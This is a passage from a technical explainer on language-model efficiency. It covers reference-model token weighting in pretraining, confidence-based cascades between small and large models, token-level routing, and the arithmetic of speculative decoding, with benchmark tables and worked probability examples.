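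One method trains a reference model on carefully chosen text, then computes each token's loss under the target model minus its loss under the reference. The target model still reads every token, but its training loss counts only those with the largest differences, which were 60% of tokens for TinyLlama. The reference was no larger than the target, since both started from the same base model. It had only received further training on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. TinyLlama's average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 21.6% with ordinary training to 38.1% with this method. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 55.8% to 66.2%.

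Most of this gain seems to depend on the reference's better data. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference trained on the same web pages as the target, and chose tokens by the reference's own loss and entropy. On six of the benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while the reference trained on better data raised it by 22.6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the scoring rules also differed.

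A reference model trained on chosen text approximates the distribution of that text, so a large loss difference can mean that a token is learnable, that it resembles the chosen text, or both. Loss on the discarded tokens rose considerably during training, which means the model got worse at predicting those tokens in web pages. Its developers accepted this because they wanted a model that was good at mathematics.

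### Token selection in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods tend to adjust how much each token counts instead of discarding tokens outright. *MuCPT* (2025), which adapts a model to text about music, reduces a token's weight when a reference trained on high-quality music text has a high loss on it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, use the loss difference $\Delta_t$ at token $t$, minus its average $\bar\Delta$ over the passage, to set the weight

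$$w_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(2\,\sigma(\Delta_t-\bar\Delta),\;0.8,\;1.2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and "clip" keeps the result between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with an average difference has a weight of 1, and one about 0.4 nats above average reaches the maximum. The reference is a version of the same model that has been through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Developers usually have such a model from an earlier round of training, so it costs nothing extra.

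The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks after training on 50 billion tokens near the end of pretraining.

| Model | All tokens equal | RHO-1 | ReMiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 22.4% | 23.1% | 27.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 41.1% | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| Youtu-LLM-2B | 36.8% | 32.2% | 38.6% |

RHO-1 was worse than ordinary training for two of the three models. Huang and colleagues say this is because RHO-1 discards tokens, which disrupts the coherence of the text and weakens the training signal. Another possible reason is that RHO-1 depends on a good choice of training data for the reference model, and here researchers with a competing method made that choice.

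Post-trained models are poor references for measuring missing knowledge, but one works well here because the aim is to identify useful tokens. The reference's advantage over the smaller model was often largest on words such as "Therefore", "So" and "Adding". A writer could often replace "Therefore" with "So" without changing the argument, so part of the difference reflects a preferred way of reasoning rather than a fact the smaller model lacks. This makes the weights unreliable as estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

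Token selection has also spread to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) reports that reference-based methods bring substantial improvements but argues that more practical and flexible methods are needed. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) reports a small gain from RHO-1 for Llama 3.2 3B. RHO-1's overall score, the average of general ability and competition mathematics, was 29.8, compared with 28.7 for training on all tokens and 28.3 for training on randomly chosen ones. RHO-1 and random choice both preserved general ability better than training on all tokens, scoring 44.9 and 45.3 against 40.8, so much of the benefit came from training on fewer tokens, however they were chosen. Choosing tokens by loss difference helped in mathematics, where RHO-1 scored 14.7 and random choice 11.3, but training on all tokens scored highest, at 16.7.

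### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one only for some inputs. The simplest rule is to call the larger model whenever the small one's confidence is low. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule and examines when the simple one matches it.

Let $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the small and large models answer input $x$ correctly, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of $1-a_1(x)$. Calling the large model has an expected cost of $1-a_2(x)+c$. It is therefore best to call the large model exactly when

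$$a_2(x) - a_1(x) > c$$

Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of answering one question correctly and a 60% chance on another, while the large model's chances are 45% and 95%. A rule based on the small model's confidence would send the 40% question to the large model first, for a gain of 5 percentage points, although sending the other would gain 35. If each use of the large model carries a penalty of 10 points, only the second question is worth sending, even though the small model is more confident on it.

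The left side of the rule is the difference between the two models' expected zero-one losses. This equals the difference between their excess risks under that loss, because the part due to real variety in the answers cancels out, as it does for log loss. But a larger model can have a lower log loss and still choose the same answer as the smaller one, in which case calling it does not reduce the expected zero-one loss.

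Confidence is enough when it ranks inputs in the same order as the gain does. This happens, for example, when the larger model is equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three situations in which the rule breaks down, using image classifiers:

- The larger model was a specialist, trained on all the dog photographs in a collection but few of the others. The confidence rule sent it pictures of other things, on which it was worse than the small model.
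- Some classes had random labels in the training data. Neither model could do better than chance on those images, yet the small model's low confidence sent them on anyway.
- Some classes were rare in training but common in the test. The larger model handled them better, and confidence alone didn't reveal where.

Random labels are the classifier's version of "Vänern is", since no amount of extra knowledge would help.

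A working system can't run the large model to decide whether it needs it. The researchers therefore recorded both models' results on held-out images and trained a small network to use the small model's output probabilities to predict the gain from running the large one. These learned rules outperformed confidence in all three situations, but helped little when both models were good at everything. When the specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule overfit, working on its training images but failing on new ones.

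If the large model output the true probabilities exactly, a rule that predicted its confidence would be estimating something the small model is already trained to estimate. Jitkrittum and colleagues think such a rule is unlikely to improve on the small model's estimate without additional information. Activations are one possible source of that information, so results from probes matter for routing.

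### Routing one token at a time

A system can switch between language models in the middle of an answer. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) paired two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They ran the small model over 7.6 million tokens generated by the large one and compared the two models' top choices for each token.

| Kind of question | Top choices differ | Difference changes the reasoning |
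|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

They filled in the last column by having the large model finish the sentence twice, once after its own token and once after the small model's. A third model then judged whether the two sentences differed in meaning. More than half of the disagreements did not change the meaning, such as "let us" for "let's". A KL divergence between the models would count many of these as gaps, so it can overstate how much a larger model would improve the answer.

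Labeling tokens this way is too slow to do while answering a question, so the researchers trained a router with 56 million parameters to predict the labels. Its inputs are the small model's 100 highest token scores, final activations and chosen token. When the router predicts that a token would change the reasoning, the large model writes that token and the small model continues. With the large model writing 12.9% of the tokens, the pair was 4.6 times as accurate as the small model alone on competition mathematics. It was 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone, with similar accuracy.

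A perfect router could have called the large model less often. On 17 competition problems that the large model had solved, routing by the slow labels solved 16, with the large model writing only 3% of the tokens. However, the labels are based on the assumption that the large model's reasoning is correct, so if both models make the same mistake, the small model is labeled good enough.

Simple confidence rules remain in use. *TokenRouter* (2026), a system for running such pairs of models efficiently, supports five routing methods. One of them, R-Stitch, passes high-entropy tokens to the large model and returns low-entropy ones to the small model. By the argument above, it should waste calls to the large model wherever many different words would be acceptable. Entropy is still a reasonable guide in reasoning text, where Fu and colleagues found that average entropy was 3.8 times as high at tokens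 that changed the reasoning as at other tokens. The waste may be greater in stories and essays, where the wording is more often a free choice.

### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks several tokens drafted by a small one in a single pass, produces text that follows the large model's distribution exactly. Let $q$ be the small model's distribution and $r$ the large one's. The standard rule accepts a drafted token $y$ with probability $\min(1, r(y)/q(y))$. Since the small model drafts $y$ with probability $q(y)$, the overall chance of acceptance is

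$$\sum_y q(y)\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r(y)}{q(y)}\Big) = \sum_y \min\big(q(y),r(y)\big)$$

This sum is the overlap of the two distributions. If the small model outputs 50/50 and the large one 90/10, the overlap is $0.5+0.1 = 0.6$. Half the time the small model drafts the token that the large model gives 90%, which is always accepted. The other half it drafts the other token, which is accepted with probability $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the overall acceptance probability is $0.5 + 0.5\times0.2 = 0.6$. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement in proportion to the amount by which $r$ exceeds $q$, which here always gives the first token. That token therefore appears with probability $0.5+0.4 = 0.9$, the same as under the large model.

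A rejection also discards every drafted token after it, so small differences in the acceptance rate matter. If each of four drafted tokens had an independent 60% chance of being accepted, one check would yield 2.3 tokens on average, including the one the large model supplies. At 90%, it would yield 4.1. Park and colleagues note that how well speculative decoding works depends largely on how closely the two distributions match.

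By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of rejection is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)/2}$, with the KL divergence in nats. In the example, the divergence is 0.368 nats, which gives a limit of 0.43. The actual rate is 0.40. Measuring the overlap also detects confident mistakes, which a comparison of entropies would miss. If the small model gives Finland 99% and the large one gives Sweden 99%, at most 2% of drafts pass.

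A good predictor of acceptance would let a program stop drafting just before a likely rejection. Park and colleagues cite several studies that adjust the length of the draft, or how often the large model checks it, based on signs of uncertainty. High entropy would be misleading after "Vänern is", where the models agree and every draft passes. A probe on the small model's activations could instead be trained to predict the overlap between the two models' distributions directly, just as other probes are trained to predict a larger model's entropy. Its labels would require almost no extra computation, because the system already computes both distributions whenever it checks a draft.

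Such labels would describe the distance from the large model, not from the truth. If both models lack the same fact, every draft may pass, including false ones.
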